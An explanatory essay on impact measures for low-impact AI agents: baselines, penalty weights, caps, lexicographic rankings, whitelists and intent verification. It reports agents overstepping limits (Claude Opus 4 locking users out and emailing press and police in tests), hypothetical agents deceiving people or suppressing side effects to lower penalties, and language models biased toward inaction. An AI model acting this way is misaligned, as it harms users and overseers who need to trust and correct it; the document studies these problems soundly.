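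Under the future-tasks method, the robot at the dam gets no credit for saving the mill in the valley, because the idle agent could never have reached a mill that the flood had destroyed. But it loses almost nothing by saving the mill, provided it could still open the valve and cause what would have happened anyway. The simple count of changed facts penalized the rescue by w × 0.41, whereas this method leaves the robot close to indifferent, so a small reward for protecting the valley would be enough to make it act.

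In small grid environments, the version without the idle agent interfered with the sushi in every episode, while the version with it never did. Neither broke the vase on the way to the goal. A simpler reward for being able to return to the starting state also protected the vase, but it failed when the task required an irreversible action. In a puzzle where coins disappear when collected, taking the first coin made it impossible to return to the starting state, so the agent then had no further reason to be careful with the boxes around it.

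Calculating the credit exactly ran out of memory on the largest puzzle, and estimating it with a neural network was less reliable. With the estimates, adding the idle agent reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 incidents per episode. However, the agent using these estimates still caused about one side effect per episode on the largest puzzle, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

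### Making the rescue the task

Turner tested whether an agent with a stepwise baseline would do more damage when it had a good reason to. In his burning-building environment, the agent should break through an obstacle if the building is on fire and leave it alone otherwise. His agent did both. Dealing with the fire was part of its task, so the reward could outweigh the penalty for breaking the obstacle.

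An inaction baseline is therefore compatible with protective work that someone has asked for. If the robot's orders include the dam and the rescue scores 1, then at a weight of 2 it closes the valve and ends up 0.18 ahead. Larger rescues may still incur a penalty greater than any permitted score, as Armstrong and Levinstein accept in their asteroid example. The test also doesn't cover a fire that breaks out while the agent is doing something else, which is the kind of case people usually have in mind when they call low-impact agents passive.

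### Whether passivity is a defect

Some researchers do not consider unprompted rescue part of the agent's job. In the discussion under the Vika post, a commenter observed that killing someone through inaction feels different from merely doing nothing, and asked whether impact measures account for this. Krakovna answered that they don't. The baseline represents what happens by default, whether or not it is good. If people never deploy the agent and someone dies, the death is not part of the agent's impact, and she thought the word "killing" wrongly implied that the agent was responsible.

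Many moral philosophers draw a similar line with the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing equal harm. *Deontology, the paralysis argument, and altruistic longtermism* gives the example that it seems wrong to take one person's organs to save three others, but acceptable to leave one person to drown in order to save three.

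The doctrine supports less passivity than the dam robot shows. It holds that allowing harm is less bad than doing it, but that still leaves a strong reason to close a valve when doing so is easy and would save a valley. The robot's impact measure gives it no such reason. Closing the valve of a failing dam and opening the valve of a sound one both have an impact of 0.41, so rescue and sabotage receive the same penalty, which the doctrine does not justify. Measures that count only losses, such as relative reachability and the future-tasks method, are closer to the doctrine because they discourage sabotage without discouraging rescue.

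A better defence of passivity is that designers don't trust the agent's judgement about what needs preventing. A robot that intervenes whenever it predicts a disaster needs a definition of disaster, and an error in that definition could lead it to lock people in their homes for their own protection. On this view, designers accept passivity so that they don't have to trust the agent's values, which is reasonable as long as somebody else can prevent the disaster.

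### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue in *The Paralysis Argument* that taking the difference between doing and allowing seriously leads to doing almost nothing. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other drivers. A delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilizes an egg, so a trip that delays enough people may well change who is born. Those born go on to affect more and more people, causing some fatal accidents and preventing others.

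The driver has no reason to expect more harm than benefit from all this, but the two don't cancel out if harms count for more. Suppose causing a death weighs twice as much as preventing one. A trip that eventually causes 100 deaths and prevents 100 others then has a balance of −100, which the groceries can't outweigh. If the driver stays at home, they only allow whatever deaths occur. MacAskill and Mogensen compare acting to being paid a dollar to roll enchanted dice that will either save a life or kill someone. Most people who believe in constraints against harm would refuse to roll.

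MacAskill and Mogensen regard the conclusion as absurd and use it to argue against the principles that lead to it. One reply, from the philosopher James Lenman, is that effects nobody could foresee have no bearing on whether an act is right. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that it is hard to say which effects count as unforeseeable. If they are those below some fixed probability, then a person would have to ignore a risk just under that level even if it threatened a million lives. Their own solution is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future, which could be important enough to outweigh the reasons for doing nothing. This does not help anyone designing a low-impact agent, because an agent with that duty would aim for enormous effects.

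Armstrong and Levinstein's measure avoids the problem in a way closer to Lenman's. It compares probabilities, and a trip to the supermarket barely changes the probability of any particular outcome decades later. Chances of harm and benefit cancel before the measure assigns any penalty, whereas the moral principle weighs each harm separately. The measure requires no cut-off between foreseeable and unforeseeable outcomes, because a tiny change in probability adds only a tiny amount of impact.

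The agent becomes paralyzed again if it compares its actions with a single predicted course of events. Lindner and colleagues warn that in a chaotic environment, where small disturbances grow, the world after any action will look very different from the baseline. The agent then either does nothing or, at a lower penalty weight, cannot distinguish a change in the weather from a catastrophe. They recommend comparing probabilities instead.

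Krakovna and colleagues have a reason to want the opposite. Suppose a visitor has a 10% chance of walking in and knocking over a vase. The agent should not stop the visitor on days when the vase would have been broken, and should not break the vase itself on other days. If the baseline is only an average, with the vase broken 10% of the time, an agent could protect the vase from every visitor, break it itself on one day in ten, and show no impact. To prevent this, the agent has to know what would have happened on that particular day. Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to provide this knowledge outside a simulation.

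Philosophers also describe cases in which staying still does harm. In one that MacAskill and Mogensen take from Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws a person on top of someone else, who will suffocate unless the person moves. Lying there seems to be more than merely allowing a death. An agent driving a moving car is in much the same position, and choosing an empty output as the null action doesn't make the agent innocent of the harm that results.

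The red light case also resembles what philosophers call *letting oneself do harm*, which means failing to stop a harm that one has already set in motion. *Letting Climate Change* argues that this is an unusual kind of allowing harm, one that carries extra moral weight because of the person's own involvement. Inaction from the start captures that weight because the agent remains answerable for the whole chain of events, whereas the stepwise baseline ignores the agent's involvement once it has taken its first step.

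### Restraint and intervention in language models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets firm rules against a short list of catastrophic acts. These rules limit what Claude itself may do and do not give it goals to promote. For example, Claude must never help with a biological weapons attack, but the rule does not tell it to do whatever would prevent one. Claude can therefore always satisfy all the rules at once by refusing. Rules that required Claude to prevent catastrophes could conflict, since stopping one attack might mean helping with another. Anthropic accepts that limiting only Claude's own actions will give bad results in some unusual cases, in exchange for predictable behaviour.

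The constitution applies this only to its firm rules. In other cases, it warns against assuming that an unhelpful answer is safe. A general impact penalty makes no such distinction, because it doesn't penalize inaction, no matter what the agent fails to do.

Some language models lean towards inaction even without an impact penalty. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025), compared several models with samples of Americans on moral dilemmas and found that the models favoured inaction more strongly. Most models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so asking whether to act and asking whether to refrain could produce opposite advice. Comparing models before and after fine-tuning suggested that these biases come from training them as chatbots. Because a change of wording can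 reverse the models' advice, their bias towards inaction is a poor substitute for a deliberately chosen baseline.

Other models have intervened without being asked. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which the model had command-line access, was told to take initiative, and saw evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. It often locked the users out of systems or emailed the press and the police. Anthropic warned that such interventions could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information. The dam robot could make the same mistake if it acted on its own judgement, because anyone who wanted the valve closed could get the robot to close it by convincing it that the dam was about to fail.

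## Setting the strength of the penalty

Even when the rescue is part of its task, the robot at the dam closes the valve only if the penalty weight w is low enough. Designers therefore still have to choose w, and the formula u − wI gives them little guidance. Lindner and colleagues point out that the weight also has to convert units, because the task score and the impact measure may be in unrelated units. A weight of 10 could overwhelm the task score under one impact measure and be negligible under another.

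### Turning the weight down

Armstrong and Levinstein conclude that it doesn't seem especially safe to set the penalty weight w by the obvious procedure, which is to start with w so high that the agent does nothing and then lower it until the agent does useful work. To see why, suppose an agent has four possible plans, one of which is catastrophic. The catastrophic plan has the highest task score because the score leaves out whatever makes it a catastrophe.

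| Plan | Task score | Impact | Best plan when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | above 0.6 |
| Partial cure | 0.6 | 1 | between 0.1 and 0.6 |
| Full cure | 0.9 | 4 | between 0.0125 and 0.1 |
| Catastrophe | 1.0 | 12 | below 0.0125 |

The agent switches to a plan with more impact when w falls below the extra score divided by the extra impact. The partial cure adds 0.6 to the score for 1 unit of impact, so the agent chooses it once w falls below 0.6. The full cure adds another 0.3 for 3 more units, so its threshold is 0.1. The catastrophe adds another 0.1 for 8 more units, so its threshold is 0.0125.

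If designers start with w at 10 and keep halving it, the agent does nothing until w reaches about 0.31, when it chooses the partial cure. It chooses the full cure after two more halvings and causes the catastrophe after another three. If the designers instead started at 1 and divided by 100, the agent would go straight from doing nothing to causing the catastrophe.

Armstrong and Levinstein worry that designers could take a million steps through the range where the agent does nothing, then skip the safe range in a single step. Nobody knows the right penalty weight beforehand, so designers don't know how fast to approach it. Lindner and colleagues add that whatever fixed step size designers choose, the safe range may be narrower.

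Lowering w in smaller steps does not always help. Suppose the catastrophe has an impact of 5 instead of 12. At w = 0.1, the partial cure, the full cure and the catastrophe all score 0.5. Above 0.1 the agent prefers the partial cure, and below 0.1 it prefers the catastrophe. The full cure is never the single best plan, so designers who have the partial cure and lower w even slightly below 0.1 to get the full cure will get the catastrophe instead.

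Armstrong and Levinstein also object that some tasks have no safe setting. Reports and discussion of the AI having done anything at all might affect economic policy or the future development of AI. Suppose this publicity adds 20 units of impact to every plan except doing nothing. With the milder catastrophe, the impacts become 21, 24 and 25. The agent now does nothing until w falls to 0.04, and then chooses the catastrophe without ever choosing either cure. If the catastrophe's impact had been 12 before the publicity, there would still be a safe range, from 0.0125 to 0.0375. The objection is therefore strongest when useful work and catastrophe have similar impacts.

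A poor impact measure can also leave designers without a good setting for the penalty. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction scores 0.9 and releases a tonne of poison, while another scores 0.8 and releases three tonnes of oxygen. The poisonous reaction scores higher and has the lower measured impact, so the agent prefers it at every penalty weight low enough for the plant to run at all.

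Overman and Bayati adjust the weight continually, raising it after an observed violation and lowering it otherwise, so that the average rate of violations approaches a chosen target. This suits harms that people can observe and survive many times, but it doesn't help with a catastrophe that happens once.

### How wide the safe range is

Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, asked what designers would need to know to find a safe weight without listing every plan. He showed that four numbers can be enough, provided task scores run from 0 to 1:

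- L and H, the lowest and highest scores among plans that would satisfy people
- S, the most impact that any of these satisfactory plans has
- C, the least impact that any catastrophe could have

The agent will have switched to a satisfactory plan by the time w falls to (H − L)/S. An unsatisfactory plan scores less than L even if it has no impact, while the best satisfactory plan scores at least H − wS, which is more than L once w is below (H − L)/S. A catastrophe can't be the best plan while w is above 1/C, because the agent accepts no plan with an impact above 1/w.

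The safe range is guaranteed to exist if the first of these weights is larger than the second. Turner calls the range α-buffered if it is at least 1 + α times as large, which gives his simplified criterion:

(C/S) × (H − L) ≥ 1 + α

In Turner's example, every catastrophe has at least 10 times the impact of the satisfactory plans, and the best and worst satisfactory plans differ by 0.3 in score. Multiplying 10 by 0.3 gives 3, so α is 2. Once designers have lowered w far enough to be sure of a satisfactory plan, they could divide w by 3 before a catastrophe became possible.

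The criterion can be refined because a catastrophe has to beat both doing nothing and the satisfactory plans. It can beat the satisfactory plans only when w is below (1 − L)/(C − S). If the worst satisfactory plan in Turner's example scores 0.4, the ratio rises from 3 to 4.5.

For the original four plans, with both cures counted as satisfactory, L is 0.6, H is 0.9, S is 4 and C is 12. The simplified criterion gives 0.9, which guarantees nothing. The refined criterion divides 0.075 by 0.05 to give 1.5, a buffer of 0.5. It also gives designers a weight to use on the first try, 0.075, at which the agent chooses the full cure. The true margin is larger, since the catastrophe doesn't become the best plan until the weight falls to 0.0125, but calculating it requires knowing all four plans. If the catastrophe's impact is cut to 5, neither criterion guarantees anything.

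The example also shows that an agent is safer when it has a good modest plan available. If it could only do nothing or cause the catastrophe, it would choose the catastrophe at any weight w below about 0.083. If it could also choose the full cure, it would cause the catastrophe only once w fell to 0.0125, because the catastrophe would add little to what the cure achieves.

Turner explains the same effect with odd jobs. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays $45 for four. Someone who values an hour at $11.25 breaks even on the newspapers but comes out $8.75 ahead by mowing. The newspaper route is the better choice only if an hour is worth less than about $8.33, because the route pays $25 more for three more hours of work.

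### Where to start, and how fast to go

A buffer is a ratio, so designers can't tell from it which weights are safe. Turner poses this as an exercise in which a team has proved that its agent has a buffer of 1, and plans to start at w = 1 and reduce the weight modestly until it gets good results. The plan is flawed because nobody has shown that w = 1 is safe.

Suppose the team measured the same impacts in units a thousand times larger. The four plans would have impacts of 0, 0.001, 0.004 and 0.012, and the agent would switch plans at weights of 600, 100 and 12.5. The buffer would stay the same, but a team that started with a weight of 1 would get the catastrophe immediately.

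Turner suggests starting with 1/w equal to the impact of making one paperclip, then increasing 1/w by that amount at each step. The first increase halves w, and later ones reduce it by smaller proportions, so no step could skip a safe range that has a buffer of 1. But the starting point may not be safe unless the measure assigns a sensibly small impact to making a paperclip.

The designers also have to stop lowering the penalty once they get a satisfactory plan, because lowering it further for a better one reduces the safety margin. Starting with a strong penalty takes time, which gives developers in a race a reason to start with a weaker one.

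### When the useful plan is itself vast

Turner's theorem is most reassuring if catastrophes have far more impact than useful plans. He admits that people will still have to estimate the ratio between the two informally, but thinks they will at least be reasoning about the right thing. With a difference of 0.3 between satisfactory scores, the simplified criterion guarantees nothing once the ratio falls below about 3.3. The ratio for a spam filter should be well above this. The guarantee weakens for more ambitious tasks, because they need plans with more impact (a larger S) while the smallest catastrophe stays the same size.

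The earlier disease examples show how much this depends on the measure. In Armstrong and Levinstein's measure, the cure had an impact of 0.94. Impact in that measure is a change in probability, which can't exceed 1, so even the end of the world would have only 1.06 times the impact of the cure. In the toy example of reachability, eradicating the disease and killing the patient had the same impact.

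Attainable utility does better if the auxiliary goals are suitable. If buying the laboratories is the smallest step that people would call dangerous, the example with 100 goals gives a ratio of about 18 (0.2 to 0.011), and a difference of 0.3 in score leaves a margin of more than 5. But if 60 of the goals concern the disease, the cure has more impact than buying the laboratories, and the guarantee no longer holds.

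Turner's narrower penalty on gains in power does worst when the agent has to discover the cure, because the research has 100 times the measured impact of buying the laboratories.

The theorem is therefore more useful for rejecting measures than for defending ambitious projects. Designers can estimate S and C for the intended job, and if the two are close, they should change the measure or the job before adjusting the weight.

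### A hard cap

Designers could instead cap the impact, so that the agent chooses the highest-scoring plan whose impact is within the cap. In the example, a cap of at least 1 but below 4 gives the partial cure, and a cap of at least 4 but below 12 gives the full cure. If the catastrophe's impact were only 5, a cap of 4 would still give the full cure, but no weight could reliably do so.

Turner proved more generally that if some weight would select a plan, some cap would too, but that the reverse is false. Lindner and colleagues describe w as the weight at which the penalized agent makes the same choice as an agent under a constraint. When the agent chooses from a few separate plans, as here, there may be no such weight.

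Turner nevertheless prefers weights, partly because designers can usually loosen a weight further than a cap before the agent chooses a catastrophic plan. In the original example, designers who have just reached the full cure can divide w by 8 before this happens, but can only triple a cap. The catastrophic plan adds little to the score, so a weighted penalty for its impact can outweigh the gain. Under a cap, the agent will choose the plan for any gain in score once its impact is within the limit.

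For the same reason, a capped agent has no incentive to reduce its impact further once it is within the cap. Suppose one way of producing a cure scores 0.90 with an impact of 1.5, and another scores 0.91 with an impact of 4. Under a cap of 4, the agent chooses the second to gain 0.01. With a penalty weight of 0.05 instead, the totals are 0.825 and 0.71, so it chooses the first.

In a comment on Turner's post, Donald Hobson argued for a cap because a plan with an enormous impact might have an even greater utility. Turner replied that utility can't exceed 1, which removes that particular danger.

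Both rules allow useful work even if every act has some impact. An agent with a weighted penalty acts when the benefit exceeds the penalty, so it does many small jobs but may refuse a long one whose penalties add up before any reward arrives. An agent with a cap on its total impact works freely until it reaches the cap and then has to stop, so it may refuse any job it can't finish within the limit.

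### Putting low impact first

A stricter approach ranks low impact above the task. The agent first finds the plans with the lowest impact and considers the task only when choosing among them. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), which studies such rankings with AI safety in mind, explains that the tiniest improvement in the first aim outweighs a large improvement in the second.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents learning algorithms that provably converge to the best behaviour under a ranking of objectives, and uses them to impose safety constraints. But if low impact ranks above reward and every action except doing nothing has some impact, the agent will do nothing, however large the reward. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, found that training language-model agents on a penalty alone has the same effect.

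Nayebi gets a similar ranking with ordinary weights. If the task score runs from −B to B and c is the smallest impact above zero that the measure can register, the weight on impact must be more than 2B/c times the weight on the task. With B = 1, c = 0.01 and a task weight of 1, the weight on impact must exceed 200. The smallest measurable impact then incurs a penalty of more than 2, which is the difference between the worst and best task scores. Nayebi proves that the best policy for such an agent has no measured impact.

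This agent's highest-ranked score rewards it for proposing an action and waiting for a person to approve it, so it isn't simply idle. The proof assumes that the agent can always send some truthful message with zero impact, which is plausible for a proposal. It is much less plausible that the agent could carry out a cure with no measurable impact, and in the version with many rounds, Nayebi treats any round with measurable impact as a safety failure.

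How much work the agent can do therefore depends on how coarse the impact measure is. If the auxiliary goals concern only the off switch and the power supply, most medical work has a measured impact of exactly zero. A measure fine enough to detect changes in patients' lives would rule out almost all treatment.

In the version with many rounds, the guarantee holds only if the safety scores outweigh everything the agent might gain later. If the agent values the next round at least half as much as the present one, raising the weight on waiting for approval isn't enough, and designers would also have to limit the rewards. Nayebi lists automatic adjustment of the weights as future work.

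Allowing some slack makes the ranking less severe. The agent might accept any plan whose impact is within 4 units of the lowest possible, then choose the one with the best task score. Since doing nothing has zero impact, this is the same as capping impact at 4. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) cites earlier work that made a more general connection, recasting constrained problems as a series of rankings with slack.

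### Putting the task first

Slack can also apply to the task. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), the task comes first, and slack is how much task performance people will give up to reduce side effects. One agent must push a box across a room as quickly as possible, and its usual route dirties a rug.

The agent first learns which actions cause damage, either from human feedback or by exploring. An algorithm then calculates the best possible performance with and without those actions. The difference is the smallest slack that lets the agent avoid damage. If the direct route takes 20 seconds and the best route around the rug takes 23, the slack is 3 seconds. Slack is measured in the same units as the task, so nobody has to convert damage to the rug into seconds.

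In simulated box-pushing and driving tasks where damage was avoidable, this slack was typically no more than 15% of the task's expected cost. When Saisubramanian and colleagues allowed only part of it, the agents tended to do more damage, while the cost of the task changed little. If rugs cover every route, damage is unavoidable and the algorithm finds no finite slack, so the researchers set it to 15% in those tests.

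An agent with this ranking stays useful even when every act has some impact, because it does the job in the least damaging way it can find within its slack. Too much slack can still leave the job undone, since not delivering the box is the surest way to protect the rug. The agent will also use up all its slack even if doing so reduces the damage only very slightly.

Thresholds can also have odd effects over a long task. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a maze with four rows of bad tiles, where avoiding each row takes two extra steps. A sensible agent would go around the worst tiles and walk over the milder ones, but neither thresholding method the paper examines can produce this behaviour. The agent's prospects improve as it nears the goal, so a threshold that affects its choices early in the maze may stop affecting them later.

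Saisubramanian and colleagues intend their method only for side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. The restriction matters because, of the four plans, an agent that puts the task first and has no slack chooses the catastrophic one.

| Rule | Choice if the catastrophe has impact 12 | Choice if it has impact 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.3 | Partial cure | Partial cure |
| Weight of 0.05 | Full cure | Catastrophe |
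| Cap of 4 | Full cure | Full cure |
| Low impact first, no slack | Nothing | Nothing |
| Task first, no slack | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Task first, slack of 0.2 | Full cure | Full cure |

The cap of 4 and the slack of 0.2 work here because they happen to suit these plans. The cap is safe only if every catastrophe has a measured impact above 4, and the slack is safe only if some harmless plan scores at least 0.8. If the best cure scored 0.75, the catastrophe would be the only plan within the slack, and the agent would carry it out. This is most likely with an ambitious task, where safe methods may score well below the best possible.

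## Exempting the intended result from the penalty

A plain impact measure counts the benefits of a cure as impact, along with its side effects, whatever weight or cap designers choose. To let the agent cure anyone, designers have to loosen the penalty enough to allow for both, which also leaves more room for harm. They could instead exempt the intended result, in this case people getting well, and keep a heavy penalty on side effects.

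An exemption also seems necessary because an agent that is penalized for every consequence of its success has a reason to suppress those consequences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher who wrote Arbital's article on low impact, illustrates this with an agent that has to paint all cars pink while changing as little else as possible. People's surprise at seeing their cars pink counts as a change, so the agent could lower its impact by obscuring their vision. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) also mentions that it could subtly change people's brains. Similarly, an agent that has cured a disease could try to keep patients from finding out that they are well.

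Daniel Filan's *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* uses the pink car as one of its tests. When the owner sees the pink car, he will post about it online, which changes many computers and many people's minds in ways that are hard to reverse. To pass, the agent should not interfere with the owner. An agent fails by interfering if its designers told it to do the task and otherwise keep the world as close as possible to how it was, or to how it would have been without the agent.

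Yudkowsky calls the owner's surprise an allowed consequence, meaning an effect that people accept as part of the task and don't want the agent to prevent. It is hard to define allowed consequences without also allowing disasters.

### Making everything after the task free

The simplest rule penalizes the agent for what it does to complete the task and exempts whatever the completed task then causes. An agent painting people's cars would be penalized for stealing the paint, but not for the owners' gasps when they see the cars.

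Arbital shows that this exempts too much. Suppose the paint consists of microscopic pink machines that copy themselves. Once the cars are pink, the task is complete, but the machines keep multiplying and eventually consume everything around them. The owners' surprise and the spread of the machines both follow from the paint being on the cars, so the rule exempts both. The rule also gives the agent a reason to delay side effects, because it doesn't penalize any that the agent can postpone until the task is complete.

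Describing the task more precisely helps only a little. Yudkowsky's example instruction is to "just" paint the cars pink, and he lists several ways an agent could get "just" wrong. It could paint everything pink in case some of it is a car, or build another AI that paints the cars and keeps acting afterward. Each addition to the instruction rules out one of these failures, so the instruction becomes the endless list of conditions that impact measures were supposed to replace.

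### A list of permitted effects

Designers could instead write a list of exempt effects, called a whitelist, and penalize all others. A whitelist fails more safely than a list of forbidden effects, because the penalty applies by default when the agent finds a new way to change the world.

Turner proposed a whitelist in *Worrying about the Vase* before he moved on to attainable utility. His agent keeps an estimate of what each object is, such as 90% vase and 10% bowl, and incurs a penalty when the estimate shifts in a way that isn't on the list. People build the list by showing the agent examples of acceptable changes. Each entry allows a change in only one direction, so an agent allowed to turn sick people into healthy ones is still penalized for the reverse. In 100 small, randomly generated grid worlds, an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. The agent with the whitelist broke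 almost none, although it failed to finish up to 10 of the worlds when its sensors were noisy.

Turner's penalty applies to any change not on the whitelist, whoever causes it, so the agent has a reason to stop people from making such changes. For example, Filan notes in *Test cases for impact regularisation methods* that whitelists work poorly when somebody nearby is eating sushi. Turner expected that an agent permitted to cure cancer would probably cure people and then put them in stasis, because living people break things. A commenter on *Worrying about the Vase* considered this the most damning problem, because a safeguard should do no harm when designers add it to an AI that already shares human values, and this one would make such an AI worse.

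With an inaction baseline, the agent isn't penalized when the person eats the sushi, because that would have happened anyway. But it is still penalized for anything the patients it saves go on to break, because without its help they would have died and broken nothing.

A stricter kind of whitelist forbids unlisted changes altogether. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe a robot that has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes require moving a box that might contain something fragile, or opening a closed door. The robot sorts the features of the house into those it may change, those it must not change and those nobody has mentioned, and treats the unmentioned ones as forbidden. It then looks for the best plan that changes only permitted features. Zhang and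 colleagues point out that there may be no such plan, in which case the robot can't do the job until somebody extends the list.

Whitelists also have loopholes, because an entry can cover more than its writers intended. An entry for "the population rises" exempts any rise, by any means. In the discussion of *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, a commenter describes an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. In a vase factory, the belt carries the vase to the next stage of production, but elsewhere it may carry the vase off the edge and break it. People therefore can't tell whether to whitelist "vase goes onto belt" without knowing what the belt does.

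Other effects aren't on the list because the agent's categories don't describe them. In Turner's example, a strong magnet passes over a hard drive and erases the data. The object is still a hard drive, so his agent would incur no penalty.

### Exempting what most methods have in common

Yudkowsky looked for a rule that could distinguish the owners' surprise at a pink car from machines spreading and consuming the surroundings, without anyone judging which effect is good. He suggested that almost any way of painting a car pink leads to people seeing a pink car, but very few lead to such machines. On this view, the agent should be penalized only for consequences that are unusual for the task.

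*Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* contains a later version, in a list of design principles reproduced from a fiction-writing project that Yudkowsky describes in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. In this version, the agent looks for a solution with few downstream effects except those tied to almost any non-extreme way of doing the task. Yudkowsky's example is an enchanted broom filling a cauldron. On average, across many ways of filling a cauldron, the workshop stays dry, so flooding it counts as impact. According to the same text, the idea is much easier to put into words than into mathematics.

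A simple formula shows what the mathematics would have to supply. Let eᵢ be the size of effect i under the agent's plan, and mᵢ its average size over the ordinary ways of doing the task. The agent's impact is then

I = the sum over all effects i of max(eᵢ − mᵢ, 0)

If ordinary cures raise the population by a million, the penalty exempts the first million people added. If a self-spreading treatment reaches a billion people who never had the disease, and ordinary treatments reach no such people, the penalty counts all billion.

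The average depends on how designers count the ways of doing the task. Suppose there are ten sensible methods of painting a car and a thousand possible designs for a self-copying pink machine. If every method counts equally, 99% of them involve machines that spread, so spreading counts as a normal consequence of painting cars. Excluding extreme methods would fix this, but someone would have to define "extreme".

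One way to define the exemption is by precedent. Yudkowsky's 2016 article describes conservative planning, in which the agent prefers plans that resemble ones people have approved or that already occur around it. If asked for a burrito, such an agent would cook one instead of assembling it with nanotechnology. Precedent works well for burritos and cars but badly for a cure that nobody has found, because there are no ordinary ways of producing it. The agent would have to imagine a range of possible cures and average over them, so the exemption would depend on what it imagined. In the fictional list, a separate component that plays no part in searching for plans decides which impacts are intrinsic to a task. The planner then can't widen the exemption to fit its plans, although the component could still be wrong.

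### Shutting down a nuclear plant

Typical consequences are also the wrong standard when the job is to prevent harm. Arbital gives the example of an agent that has to shut down a nuclear power plant. People would want it to do everything reasonable to prevent a release of radioactivity, rather than aim for the release typical of a shutdown.

Suppose ordinary shutdowns release 3 units of radioactivity on average. The agent can shut the plant down quickly, which scores 1 on the task and releases 3 units, or carefully, which scores 0.95 and releases none. The formula penalizes neither, so the agent chooses the quick shutdown for its higher score. If the formula also penalized releases below the average, it would penalize the careful shutdown for releasing too little.

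Designers could exempt only the smallest effect that any method has, instead of the average effect. At least one method releases nothing, so the quick shutdown would be penalized for all 3 units it releases. At a penalty weight of 0.2, the quick shutdown's total falls to 0.4, and the agent chooses the careful shutdown.

But this repair brings back the original problem with the cure. Patients could be cured without noticing, for instance if they were treated under anaesthetic during another operation and never told. The smallest possible amount of noticing is therefore zero, so the agent is penalized for every patient who finds out and has a reason to keep the cure secret. Getting the right result requires using the average for patients noticing and the minimum for radiation, and the only reason to treat the two effects differently is that people welcome one and fear the other.

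### Rejecting steps that do not advance the task

Turner's 2018 proposal takes another approach, called intent verification. It still counts the intended result toward the penalty, but stops the agent from doing anything merely to reduce that penalty. An agent that cared only about curing people would have no reason to hide a cure, because hiding it wouldn't help cure anyone. Turner therefore adds an extra penalty of 1.01 for any step that leaves the agent no better placed to do its task than doing nothing would.

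Under a stepwise baseline, the agent already has no reason to deceive patients after it has cured them. Intent verification is meant to stop it from arranging the deception beforehand. The rule permits each step that brings the cure closer, as long as the ordinary penalty for that step isn't too high.

Intent verification wrongly blocks useful precautions that don't raise the task score. In a test case that Filan credits to Adam Gleave, an agent has nearly finished building a nuclear power plant that will soon start up, but hasn't added the safety features. If the agent's score depends only on whether the plant produces electricity, adding the safety features doesn't raise the score, so intent verification penalizes it. To avoid this, designers would have to include safety in the score.

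The rule can also delay the task. Suppose the agent is certain that it can deliver the cure at any time before a deadline and would get the same score whenever it did. Starting today is no better than waiting, so the first step incurs the extra penalty, and the agent waits until the last possible moment. When a commenter raised this, Turner agreed that it would happen in fully predictable environments but didn't expect such environments to be common. A score that fell with each day of delay would also prevent the problem.

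Armstrong objected that the rule can't reliably tell restraint from evasion, since both involve steps that are not the best ones for the task. Turner replied that such steps can still be better than doing nothing, as making one paperclip is, so some modest plans should pass, though he left open how many. Armstrong then imagined a machine that asks the agent how many paperclips to make and, when it answers "one", asks whether it is sure it doesn't want more. Confirming is a bad choice for a paperclip maker, but it is what people want from a low-impact one. The machine also offers to help the agent evade the penalty, and accepting that offer would likewise not be the most productive action.

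When each action is a whole project rather than a single small movement, a scheme for evading the penalty may pass the test because it also helps the task somewhat. Turner proposed letting the agent choose only between doing nothing and the action that would best advance the task if there were no penalty. The agent would follow the most productive plan until the impact became too high, then stop. But if the most productive way to cure cancer begins with seizing every laboratory, the agent does nothing, because it can't choose a smaller research programme. Turner acknowledged that his rule might be too strict, but he preferred that to a rule that was too lax.

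### Four effects of a cancer cure

Suppose people would accept three effects of a cure, which are that patients notice they are well, hospitals lose income and the population rises. Another version of the cure has a fourth effect, because it spreads by itself from person to person. The whitelist exempts only patients noticing they are well and the population rising. The impact figures below are invented.

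| Effect | Impact | Everything after the task is free | Whitelist | Typical consequences are free | Intent verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients notice | 2 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Counts |
| Hospital income falls | 1 | Exempt | Counts | Exempt | Counts |
| Population rises | 4 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Counts |
| Treatment spreads by itself | 20 | Exempt | Counts | Counts | Counts |

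Suppose the ordinary cure scores 0.9 and the self-spreading one scores 1 because it reaches everybody. With a penalty weight of 0.2 and no exemption, the ordinary cure totals 0.9 − 0.2 × 7 = −0.5, so the agent does nothing. If everything after the task is exempt from the penalty, the totals are 0.9 and 1, and the agent releases the self-spreading cure.

Under the whitelist, the ordinary cure is penalized only for the lost hospital income, so its total is 0.7. The self-spreading cure's total falls to −3.2. If typical consequences are exempt instead, the totals are 0.9 and −3. Both rules produce the result people want, although the typical-consequences rule does so only if somebody has counted the methods sensibly.

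Intent verification exempts nothing from the penalty, so the agent still does nothing at this weight. It also doesn't rule out the self-spreading treatment, which advances the task more than the ordinary treatment does. Only the normal penalty keeps the agent from choosing the self-spreading treatment. The agent chooses the ordinary treatment if w is between 0.005 and about 0.13.

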